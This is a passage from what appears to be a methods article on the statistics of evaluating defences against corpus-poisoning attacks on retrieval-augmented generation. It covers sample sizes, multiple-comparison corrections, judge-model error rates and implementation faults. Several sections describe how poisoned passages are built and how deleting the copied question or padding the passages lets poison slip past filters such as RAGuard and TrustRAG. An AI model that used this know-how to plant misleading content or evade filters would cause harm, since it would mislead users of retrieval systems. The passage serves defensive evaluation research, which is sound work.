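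In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues with Mistral-Nemo-12B, accuracy on Natural Questions without an attack was 69% both with TrustRAG and with no defence. If only one of the two systems answered correctly on 10% of the questions, these equal scores would still be consistent with TrustRAG lowering accuracy by five points.

The next table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing when the defence has no effect, again with 10% discordance.

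| Margin | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 340 |
| 3 points | 690 | 950 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,140 |
| 1 point | 6,180 | 8,560 |

At the same discordance, a test of whether a filter like FilterRAG costs less than 0.2 points of accuracy would need about 155,000 questions.

A defence can pass a non-inferiority test even if it causes a statistically significant drop in accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls by one point, with a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1.5 points, the defence is non-inferior at a margin of two points.

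The margin is meaningful only if the evaluator chooses it for practical reasons and before seeing the results. Otherwise the evaluator can easily choose one that the data happen to satisfy. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how prompt wording affects language models that grade answers, acknowledges that it set its threshold for a meaningful effect after the first results were in. Kaplan reports the smallest margin that each comparison would satisfy, so readers can apply their own standard, and also states that the five-point reference value was not fixed before the measurements.

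### Do larger tests cost too much?

Some tests are small because labelling the data is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. It would be unreasonable to expect a set ten times that size.

Poisoning tests for RAG take less work to extend, because existing datasets supply the questions and a language model writes the rest. Checking 1,000 wrong answers by hand at one minute each would take about 17 hours.

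SDAG, RevPRAG and D-SCAN were each evaluated on at least 1,000 questions per dataset, so larger tests are feasible. In a related field, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that language models do not mention in their reasoning. It compared answers on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs and found effects as small as 1.5 points.

Published costs for the larger RAG evaluations are hard to find, but they can be roughly estimated. Suppose a defence calls the language model ten times per question, each call uses 1,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $1. Testing the defence on 1,000 questions then costs $10. A study with 100 combinations of defence, model, dataset and attack would cost $1,000, or $100 with 100 questions per combination. The price and the number of calls are assumptions, and a more expensive model could multiply the total.

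The objection is stronger for attacks that adapt to the defence. Kumar and Sahaym allowed their attacker 500 queries per passage. At that limit, optimising five passages for each of 1,000 questions would take up to 2.5 million queries per defence. An evaluator could run such an attack on a smaller set of questions and report the smallest gap that set can detect, while using the full set for attacks that need no optimisation.

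Authors on a fixed budget can also test fewer settings and ask more questions in each. Ten combinations with 1,000 questions each require as many answers as 100 combinations with 100 questions each. With 10% discordance, testing ten combinations lowers the detectable gap from 8.9 to 2.8 points but shows less about how the defences perform with other models and attacks.

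## What changes when many defences and settings are compared at once?

Most papers on RAG defences include a table of several defences, with the lowest ASR in each column in bold. Even if all the defences were equally good, chance would usually put one of them ahead.

### The best of seven equal defences

Suppose seven defences all have a true ASR of 10%, and an evaluator tests each on its own set of 100 questions, so every score has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the lowest of the seven scores will be 1.35 standard errors below the true value, and the highest will be the same distance above it. The scores therefore span about 8 points, from roughly 6% to 14%, and the defence with the lowest score looks about 4 points better than it is.

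If all seven defences are tested on the same questions, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the average spread falls to about 5.7 points and the winner's score is about 2.9 points too high.

Chance also puts the winner ahead of the runner-up, by an average of 1.8 points with independent scores and 1.3 points with the correlated ones. The one-point steps from RobustRAG (9%) to AstuteRAG (10%) to TrustRAG (11%) on Natural Questions are smaller than either average.

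This exaggeration arises even without a significance test, because the reader looks at the lowest number. It is largest when several defences are close together. A defence that is far better than the rest would win in almost any sample, so its score needs little correction. An evaluator can remove the bias by testing the winner and its main rivals again on new questions.

### How many comparisons one study can contain

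The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers seven defences, 13 attacks and 15 datasets (five standard ones and ten expanded variants). A study that tested every defence with every attack on every dataset would have 195 combinations of attack and dataset. Seven defences form 21 pairs, so comparing every pair in every combination would take 4,095 comparisons. If the defences were all equally good, about 205 of these comparisons would still show a significant difference at a 5% false-positive rate. Each defence would also come first in about 28 of the 195 combinations by chance.

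Some gaps in the benchmark are too small to be significant even alone, such as the two points by which the filter for improbable text lowers the ASR of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions. As a single result on 100 questions, that gap would have an exact p-value of at least 0.5. (The benchmark reports averages over five runs, so this is an approximation.)

By contrast, a reader can be confident in the gap between TrustRAG's 5% and RobustRAG's 31% failure rates in the same test, no matter how many other pairs the study compared. The p-value would be 0.000013 even if the two defences never failed on the same question.

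### Two kinds of error rate

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set, or family, of comparisons. Comparing every pair of seven defences takes 21 tests. If these tests were independent, the familywise error rate at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. But each defence appears in six pairs, so the tests are not independent, and the rate is about 44% if the defences are equally effective and their scores are normally distributed.

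Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs without correction. At least one false positive appeared in 19% of the 2,000 repetitions. If the six tests had been independent, the rate would have been 26%.

The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the gaps that a study reports as significant. If a study keeps this rate at 5% and reports 100 significant gaps, about five of them can be expected to be false. Controlling the false discovery rate gives a weaker guarantee than controlling the familywise rate, and it suits a search through many settings in which one wrong entry does little harm. The familywise rate is safer for a headline claim that one defence beats another.

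### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 21 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 21 = 0.0024. Under McNemar's exact test, even a completely one-sided gap must then reach ten questions, because nine against zero gives p = 0.0039 and ten against zero gives p = 0.0020. If only one pair is compared, six questions are enough.

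The stricter significance level also requires more questions. When 10% of questions are discordant, detecting a true four-point gap with 80% power takes about 940 questions instead of 490.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant gaps. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ m, where m is the number of comparisons. The next one only has to be below 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), the one after that below 0.05 ÷ (m − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that fails.

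The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k ÷ m, finds the largest k that passes, and declares that gap and all those with smaller p-values significant. In an invented example, an evaluator compares a new defence with six others:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
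| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five of the six gaps are significant. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections work no matter how the tests depend on each other. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but comparisons among the same defences do not always meet these conditions. A stricter version that allows any kind of dependence divides the p-value limits for m comparisons by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for 21 comparisons.

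Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether a published difference counts as significant. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG failed on 13% of questions and RobustRAG on 27%. The p-value for this difference is at most 0.038, so it is significant at the 0.05 level if it is the only comparison. If a reader also compares both defences with AstuteRAG, there are three pairs, and the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0167. The difference is then significant only if TrustRAG and RobustRAG failed on at least five of the same questions, and the published rates do not show whether they did.

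### When no correction is needed

An evaluator who names one comparison before seeing the results, such as the new defence against the strongest earlier one on a particular dataset and attack, can test it at the full 5% level and report the other results in the table as exploratory. A researcher who instead looks at 21 gaps and reports only the largest has still made 21 comparisons.

Researchers can also test several comparisons in an order fixed beforehand, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first that is not significant. This keeps the familywise error rate at 5%, but an early non-significant result leaves the later comparisons untested.

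A claim that a defence wins in every setting needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the defence's lead is significant at the 5% level in each one. If the claim is false in even one setting, it can pass only if that setting's test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. This approach has low power, because one inconclusive result is enough to leave the claim unsupported.

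The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. A paper that only compares its new defence with six others makes six comparisons, and a gap of eight questions, all favouring the same defence, is enough for significance under a Bonferroni correction. A paper that ranks all seven defences against each other makes 21 comparisons.

### Testing all the defences together

Instead of starting with pairs, an evaluator can first ask whether the results show any difference among the defences at all. Mandujano Reyes does this for language models with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which extends Miller's paired comparison to any number of systems. It splits each score into four parts:

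s = μ + α + δ + γ

For defences, μ is the overall mean, α the effect of the defence, δ the effect of the question and γ the remainder. A question that is easy for the attack has a high δ under every defence, so removing δ serves the same purpose as pairing. The test statistic F divides the variation between the defences' averages by the variation in the remainder. With only two defences, F is the square of the paired t-statistic.

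If the F-test is significant, the evaluator then compares the defences in pairs. Tukey's test is slightly less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for pairs that share a defence. With seven defences and many questions, a gap must exceed 2.95 standard errors of the difference to be significant under Tukey's test, compared with 3.04 under Bonferroni.

Mandujano Reyes applied the method to six language models with about seven billion parameters each. All answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The analysis gave F = 4.45 and p = 0.0005, so the models were not all equally accurate. When the analysis did not match answers by question, F fell to 2.90 and p rose to 0.013.

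Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without correction and three after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033, in a more detailed model that also allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject. Nearly 1,500 questions were enough to separate only two or three of the 15 pairs.

The detailed model needs a term for the individual question and one for the subject. With only the subject term, the standard error of a gap was 1.57 points, compared with 1.30 for the full model and 1.28 for the ordinary paired test. Similarly, if each batch of ten questions in a RAG evaluation shared a poisoned collection, the model would need terms for both the batch and the question.

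The overall test is less useful for RAG defences than for six similar models. If a table includes an undefended system with an ASR of 62% and TrustRAG with 5%, the p-value will be tiny whether or not the best two defences differ. The analysis also assumes that the residual variance is the same for every system, which is doubtful when one defence fails on 5% of questions and another on 60%. McNemar's test on each pair, with Holm's correction, avoids that assumption. Evaluators who still want an overall test can use the Friedman test, which Mandujano Reyes recommends as a check for yes-or-no results.

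### Do many small wins add up?

A common argument for a defence is that it wins in setting after setting, even if no single gap is significant. RAGDefender's clustering step is a good case for testing this argument. Kim and colleagues compared agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups of passages, with k-means, which assigns each passage to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They used Natural Questions with four poisoned passages for every ordinary one:

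| Model | ASR with k-means | ASR with agglomerative clustering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| Gemini | 14% | 2% | 12 points |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 19% | 8% | 11 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 18% | 7% | 11 points |

If the six results were independent and the methods equally good, all six would favour the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. But RAGDefender filters the passages before the language model sees them. If the questions and poison are the same, all six models receive the same filtered passages, and a clustering mistake on one question can cause wrong answers from all six. Some of the models are also related, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA.

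When errors are correlated across settings, a method's wins in several settings are much weaker evidence that it is better. With a correlation of 0.5 between the six gaps, one of two equally good methods would win all six comparisons about 29% of the time.

The size of the gaps is better evidence. Assuming one result for each of RAGDefender's 100 questions, the gaps for LLaMA-7B, Gemini and Vicuna-13B are significant under the exact test no matter how the failures overlap, with p-values of at most 0.041, 0.004 and 0.043 respectively. Gemini's gap would also remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six models, which lowers the threshold to 0.0083.

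### Pooling results over models

To combine the models properly, the evaluator averages the gap over all six for each question, then calculates the standard error from these 100 averages. If each model's gap has a standard error of s and any two gaps have a correlation of ρ, the average over M models has a standard error of

s × √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) ÷ M).

Using six models reduces the standard error by a factor of √6 if ρ = 0, but not at all if ρ = 1. The next table shows an invented case in which a defence leads by three points on each of six models and s is also three points.

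| Correlation between the gaps | Standard error of the average gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 points | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 points | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 points | 0.30 |

A defence's small wins on six models add up to a significant result only if the gaps are nearly independent across models. If the gaps have a correlation of 0.5, the six models provide as much information about the average gap as 1.7 independent ones.

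A bootstrap over questions accounts for the correlation, so an evaluator does not have to know it. When resampling, the evaluator keeps all 12 results (two methods with six models) for each question together, then averages the six gaps between the methods in each new sample. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

The published averages don't allow an exact calculation, but a rough one is possible. Suppose agglomerative clustering prevents 12 attack successes per model and introduces two, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points for each model. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between models, the interval for the average gap of 10.2 points would run from about 3 to 17 points. Agglomerative clustering is probably better than k-means on questions like these, but testing six models leaves the size of its advantage almost as uncertain as testing one would.

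Results from other repeated settings can overlap just as much. Kim and colleagues also tested RAGDefender with three retrievers, six models, four proportions of poison and three datasets, for 216 results in total. On MS-MARCO with equal numbers of poisoned and ordinary passages, the ASR was 2% for GPT-4o and 8% for LLaMA-7B with all three retrievers. This suggests that changing the retriever added little new information about the defence.

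Different datasets do add information, because they have different questions. Averaging a gap over three datasets with 100 questions each lowers the standard error by a factor of about √3. The result applies to the average of those three datasets. It is harder to say whether the defence would also do better on a fourth, because three datasets are a very small sample.

### Tuning on the test questions

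Researchers can also introduce selection bias before they compile a table, by trying several versions of their own defence. If they choose the version with the lowest ASR on the test questions and report that same score, the score is biased in the same way as the bold number in a table. The following calculations show how much too low the chosen version's ASR is on average, assuming every version has a true ASR of 10% and is tested on 100 questions.

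| Versions tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |

Versions of one defence usually fail on many of the same questions, so the right-hand column is the most realistic. Its figures are small, but as large as many of the gaps papers use to rank defences.

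Kim and colleagues chose two of RAGDefender's settings on Natural Questions, with six poisoned passages for every ordinary one. They tried exponents of 1, 2 and 3 for weighting the similarity between passages and got average ASRs of 6%, 5% and 7%. With three, five and seven key terms for recognising poison, the averages were 7%, 5% and 8%. They adopted an exponent of 2 and five terms, which gave the lowest averages. Their main results include the same dataset and proportion of poison.

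The evidence for using an exponent of 2 rather than 1 is weak. Four of the six models had the same ASR with both, and the difference came from Gemini (2% against 6%) and GPT-4o (3% against 5%). On 100 questions, even Gemini's difference of four percentage points would not be significant.

The bias from this tuning is probably below one point, so it cannot explain RAGDefender's lead over RobustRAG, which is often more than 50 points. Kim and colleagues also report that RAGDefender beat the other defences with every setting they tried. But the bias would matter in a comparison with another defence that also has an ASR near 5%.

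The headline result shows a similar effect. RAGDefender's ASR for Gemini is 2% in the clustering comparison, with agglomerative clustering and a poison ratio of four to one. In the retriever comparison, it is 4%, 4% and 3% for the same model, dataset and poison ratio. The paper's summary reports an ASR "as low as 0.02", which is accurate, but the full set of results better indicates what to expect from the defence.

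To avoid tuning bias, researchers can choose the settings on separate development questions, with their own wrong answers and poisoned passages, and keep those settings unchanged for the final test. If there are too few questions for two full sets, they can tune on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves and combine the two test results. The final score then includes no question tested with settings it helped to choose.

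The other defences in the table need the same tuning. If researchers tune their own defence to the dataset but run the others with default settings, part of the gap in results comes from the tuning. Testing on new questions removes the bias from choosing a version that scored well by chance, but it doesn't remove this advantage, because tuning can also make a defence truly better on that dataset.

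## Which errors remain however many runs are averaged?

Averaging reduces only random errors, which vary between questions or runs and partly cancel out as the evaluator adds data. A systematic error recurs in every run, so the average contains it in full. For example, a scorer might count every reply that mentions the attacker's answer as a successful attack, even if the reply then rejects that answer.

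An attack success rate of 10% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of three percentage points. Systematic errors in RAG evaluations can be many times larger. They come from the scorer, how the attack passages are written, the filter's threshold and faults in the code. Much of the evidence comes from two October 2026 preprints, by Dahal and Xiong and by Kumar and Sahaym, neither of which has yet passed peer review.

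### Why more questions do not help

In an invented example, a defence has a true ASR of 10%, but the scorer miscounts some failed attacks and adds four points. The measured ASR is then 14% on average, however many questions the test contains. The typical total error combines the standard error with this systematic error, or bias:

total error = √(standard error² + bias²)

| Questions | Standard error | Total error | 95% Wilson intervals that contain the true 10% |
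|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 points | 5.3 points | 68% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 4.1 points | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 4.0 points | 0% |

The larger tests look more precise, but their intervals almost always exclude the true value.

A bias does less harm in a comparison if it affects both defences alike. Let Se be the share of successful attacks that the scorer recognises (its sensitivity) and Sp the share of failed attacks that it recognises (its specificity). If the true ASR is p, then on average

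measured ASR = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

If a scorer has the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) for two defences, the measured gap is (Se + Sp − 1) times the true gap. A scorer with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% would shrink a four-point gap to 3.4 points but leave the better defence ahead. For any scorer that does better than guessing, the expected order can reverse only if the scorer's error rates differ between the two defences. They can easily differ when one defence produces short answers and the other long explanations.

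### Substring matching against human scoring

Zou and colleagues checked their substring scores by reading the replies. The table shows the attack success rates on Natural Questions without a defence. In the optimised attack, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to write the opening of each passage.

| Model | Basic attack: substring | Basic attack: human | Optimised attack: substring | Optimised attack: human |
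|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 92% | 99% | 93% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 86% | 96% | 88% |

Substring matching gave a higher ASR than human scoring in eight of the ten tests. The average difference was 2.8 points, which is small next to ASRs of around 90%, but the largest was eight points. The differences also varied between models. Under the basic attack, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 tied at 97% by substring matching but were six points apart by human scoring.

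Substring matching can also miss successful attacks. *PoisonedRAG* counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears in the reply, but a stricter version of the rule also requires the correct answer to be absent. *PURPOSE* (2026), a paper on a newer poisoning attack, gives two cases in which the stricter rule fails. In one, the reply hedged between the two answers, so the rule recorded a failed attack. In the other, the reply endorsed the attacker's answer, but the rule recorded a failure because that answer contained the correct one, "midpiece".

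### A ranking that depends on the scorer

Dahal and Xiong scored the same saved replies twice, once by substring matching and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer, the attacker's answer and the reply, but did not tell it which defence had produced the reply. The judge classified whether the reply endorsed the attacker's answer and could label a case "uncertain". The counts below are out of 100 questions with one poisoned passage each.

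| Defence | HotpotQA: substring | HotpotQA: judge (uncertain) | Natural Questions: substring | Natural Questions: judge (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| Keyword | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| Warning | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |

On Natural Questions, the keyword method leads TrustRAG by four questions under substring matching but trails it by 13 under the judge. Both scoring methods were applied to the same replies, so random variation in the questions or answers contributes nothing to this 17-question change.

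The four-question lead was not significant, so substring matching had not established a ranking. The judge's ranking has better support. The judge gave a definite verdict on both defences for 77 questions, and on these the attack succeeded seven times (9%) against TrustRAG and 18 times (23%) against the keyword method. The paired gap is −14.3 percentage points, with an interval of −24.3 to −3.9. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of at most 0.043, however many questions the attack succeeded on against both defences.

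Leaving out the other 23 questions could bias the result, because replies that are hard to judge may differ from the rest. In the worst case for TrustRAG, all 11 of its uncertain replies would be successful attacks and none of the keyword method's 13 would be. TrustRAG would then have allowed 18 successful attacks and the keyword method 20. TrustRAG would still be ahead, but the difference would be far too small to be significant.

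Dahal and Xiong also read all 40 pairs of replies on HotpotQA in which TrustRAG had changed the substring result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented successes but only six of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14, the defended reply mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. The confirmed changes give a net reduction of ten successes, compared with zero under the substring test. This may still understate the benefit, because they did not check the 40 questions on which both replies contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG's reply may reject that answer on some of those questions, which would help explain the larger reduction of 24 measured with the judge.

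Changing the scorer does not always change the ranking. Dekel and colleagues rescored their defence, SDAG, with the language model Phi-3-medium as the judge. The ASRs changed, but SDAG still beat the same system with ordinary attention. But their judge also counted any reply that included the attacker's answer as a successful attack, so this check could not detect the problem that affected TrustRAG.

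Changing the scorer can also reverse which model looks more vulnerable to a jailbreak, which is an attack that tries to make a model answer harmful requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based scorer. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### How reliable are model judges?

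A second scorer can show that two scorers disagree, but people have to read some of the replies to find out which one is right. Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 replies themselves without knowing which defence had produced them. The attacker's answer was defined for 95 of these. The judge was uncertain about 26 and agreed with the human label on 64 of the remaining 69. The sample included many difficult cases by design, so agreement on ordinary replies is probably higher.

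The judge did worse at deciding whether an answer was correct, agreeing with the human label in 50 of 68 definite cases. On 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, it marked 147 of TrustRAG's answers as uncertain, compared with 80 of the undefended system's. TrustRAG's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 14.5% to 88%, depending on how many of the uncertain answers were right. Dahal and Xiong conclude that they cannot tell whether TrustRAG preserves the quality of answers.

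A judge model that always made the same mistakes would reproduce all of its verdicts when run again, so human labels are still needed to detect its errors. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports both checks for its judge, a Qwen3 model. A second run on a sample of replies reproduced 99.1% of the verdicts, which shows that the judge is consistent. A manual review of 150 verdicts found 98.0% of them correct.

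Overall agreement can also hide errors that matter for strong defences. For *ToxicRAG* (2026), three researchers labelled 300 replies from RAG systems under attack by majority vote. The judge counted 203 successful attacks and the researchers 202, but only because its eight false positives nearly cancelled its seven misses. This balance depends on the high ASR of 67%. Pooled across the three datasets, the judge's sensitivity was 96.5% and its specificity 91.8%. At these rates, a defence with a true ASR of 2% would have a measured ASR of about 10%, mostly from false positives. *ToxicRAG* also notes that the judge and the researchers may share some errors, which comparing their labels cannot reveal.

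If the error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them by rearranging the earlier formula:

true ASR = (measured ASR + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating Se and Sp from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. The confidence interval must then include uncertainty from both this set and the test. With *ToxicRAG*'s error rates, a measured ASR of 20% would correspond to a true ASR of about 13%. But the Sp estimate comes from only 98 failed attacks, and its 95% interval runs from about 85% to 96%. Over that range, the corrected ASR varies from about 6% to 17%, even if the test has an unlimited number of questions. In a comparison, each defence also needs its own calibration replies, because the judge's error rates may differ between defences.

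More runs can increase the error from false positives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines jailbreak tests that count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many sampled replies. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, for example, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 independent harmless replies would be 64%. The paper corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after this correction. An evaluation of a RAG defence would have the same problem if it ran each question several times and counted the attack as successful when any run was flagged.

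### The question at the start of each passage

An unrepresentative attack can bias the comparison even if the scorer is perfect. *PoisonedRAG* puts the target question in front of each poisoned passage, and ordinary passages almost never contain a user's exact question. A filter can therefore do well by detecting the copied question, which an attacker could leave out.

Kumar and Sahaym tested this by deleting the question from the passages that Zou and colleagues had released and changing nothing else. They used a collection of 24,295 documents from Natural Questions. Of the 100 target questions, they used 40 to train their own filter, 20 to set thresholds and 40 for the evaluation. For each question, every filter received the same ten candidate passages. They measured the miss rate (the share of retrieved poisoned passages that the filter lets through) and the false-positive rate (the share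 of clean passages it removes).

Deleting the question raised RAGuard's miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%. The false-positive rate barely changed, from 6.5% to 6.1%, so a more lenient threshold cannot explain the result. Sampling error cannot explain it either, because a rough unpaired calculation with 40 questions gives an interval of 39 to 75 percentage points for the increase, even if the five passages for each question always had the same outcome.

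A trivial detector, which checks little more than whether a passage contains the question word for word, shows how strong the cue is. When the poisoned passages contained the question, it caught all of them and removed 2.5% of clean passages, doing better than RAGuard on both measures. Without the question, it missed 88.2% of the poisoned passages. A high detection rate on the original passages is therefore no evidence that a filter recognises false content.

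Passages are retrieved somewhat less often when the attacker leaves out the question. In Kumar and Sahaym's small collection, 93% of the shortened passages still reached the ten candidates, compared with 99% before shortening. In the full collections and without a defence, Zou and colleagues found that leaving out the question lowered the ASR from 97% to 69% on Natural Questions, but passages without it still reached an ASR of 100% on HotpotQA. Leaving out the question can therefore be reasonable for an attacker who expects a filter like RAGuard.

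The effect was much smaller for TrustRAG and RAGDefender. Kumar and Sahaym ran the filters from both released programs on all 100 questions, with five clean and five poisoned passages per question. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they contained the question and 98.0% when it was deleted from them. RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%. Both filters look for passages that resemble each other, and the five poisoned passages written for each question are still similar after the question is deleted.

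That resemblance also depends on how the attack writes its passages. On medical questions, Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned passages with randomly ordered words until they were as long as clean ones. The miss rate of their version of TrustRAG's clustering step rose from 0% to 82.7%, although 96% of the padded passages were still among the candidates. RAGuard still caught all the padded passages, because the jumbled words made them highly improbable. When the padding consisted of normal sentences, RAGuard missed 51.9%, so the choice of padding can determine which filter appears to fail.

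The number of poisoned passages can also affect how well a defence works. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the passages, with a threshold intended to flag 1% of clean retrievals. On HotpotQA, it stopped 59 of 60 attacks that used one poisoned passage per question and none of 96 that used five. With five, every retrieved passage was poisoned and the gap disappeared.

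To detect this kind of error, an evaluator can remove one cue at a time, keep everything else fixed, and report how many of the edited passages the system still retrieves. At least eight of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used passages containing the question, but only three of the 21 report a test with the question removed.

### Miss rates at different operating points

A filter that removed every passage would have a miss rate of 0%, so the miss rate is informative only together with the false-positive rate. Both rates depend on the threshold at which the filter runs (its operating point). Twelve of the 21 surveyed evaluations give no false-positive rate for the threshold they use.

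In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's clustering step missed less than 1% of the poison on both medical and financial questions. However, it removed 1.4% of clean passages on the medical questions and 66.5% on the financial ones.

The choice of threshold can also make one filter look better than another. On the financial questions, RAGuard missed 14.6% of the poison at a threshold that removed 10.4% of clean passages, and 30.9% at a threshold that removed only 5%. Suppose a rival filter missed 20% while removing 5% of clean passages. RAGuard would look better if a paper compared its 14.6% with the rival's 20%, but it would miss more poison than the rival if both removed 5% of clean passages.

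Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen poisoned passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A filter can have a high AUROC and still fail at the threshold used in deployment. On the padded medical passages, Kumar and Sahaym's own filter had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at its deployed threshold. A threshold that removed 5% of clean passages would have lowered the miss rate to 32.1%.

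A fair comparison sets each filter's threshold to remove the same share of clean passages, then compares the miss rates. The thresholds should be set on many clean passages that are not in the test. For some filters, Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold at the 99th percentile of at most 200 clean scores, which is roughly the second-highest score. With 200 independent scores, the true false-positive rate at such a threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. They used the same clean passages for all five seeds, so averaging over the seeds could not reduce this error.

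TrustRAG and RAGDefender keep or remove each passage without giving it a score, so their false-positive rates can't be matched in this way. For such filters, authors can report both the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

### Faults in the code

Researchers often rewrite earlier defences to fit their own test system, and a mistake in the new version affects every run. Kumar and Sahaym found this problem in their version of DRS, a defence that represents each passage as a list of numbers and flags passages that are unusual in directions where clean passages hardly vary. They had calibrated it on only 199 clean passages, although each passage had 384 numbers. Some directions show no variation merely because the sample is so small, and ordinary new passages then look unusual. They had also calculated the threshold for flagging passages using different directions from those in the final filter.

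The faulty version of the defence was supposed to remove about 1% of clean passages but removed 94.5% on the medical questions. The corrected version removed 3.5%. The correction also raised the miss rate from nearly zero to 70%, so a ranking by miss rate alone would have put the faulty version among the best defences.

Dahal and Xiong found a different fault in their test system, which had saved only the first line of the keyword method's final reply. On HotpotQA, the method appeared to reduce successful attacks from 60 to 23 with one poisoned passage per question, and from 96 to 26 with five. The complete replies contained the attacker's answer 60 and 91 times respectively, so by substring matching, the fault accounted for the entire 37-point improvement in the first case.

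Both faults left signs that an evaluator can look for. The false-positive rate of DRS was far above its intended 1%, and the keyword method's replies were visibly incomplete. Before comparing a defence with others, an evaluator can also run the original code in its original setting to check that it reproduces the published result.

Kumar and Sahaym's own version of TrustRAG's clustering step agreed fairly well with the released code. Their version missed 0% of the poison with the target question and 7% without it, while the released code missed 0.4% and 2.0%. They found no public code for RAGuard, so the rise in its miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3% comes only from their re-implementation. Dahal and Xiong adapted the released code for TrustRAG and the keyword method to a common test system, so the reversal between the two may not hold for the original programs.

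## What should count as a win for a defence?

A claim that defence B beats defence A should meet four conditions:

1. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the smallest gap in ASR that would matter to someone running the system.
2. The paired 95% interval for the gap lies above zero. For the stronger claim that B is better by an amount that matters, the whole interval lies above the margin.
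3. B's accuracy without an attack is no worse than A's, within a limit that the evaluator also chose in advance.
4. B keeps its lead when each defence faces an attack adapted to it.

The same scorer must be used to evaluate both defences, filters must run at comparable false-positive rates, and a gap picked from a large table of results needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Four verdicts

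Many comparisons will not meet all four conditions, and authors need accurate wording for those too. This table uses invented numbers, with a three-point margin for the ASR and a two-point limit on the loss of accuracy.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Wording |
|---|---|---|
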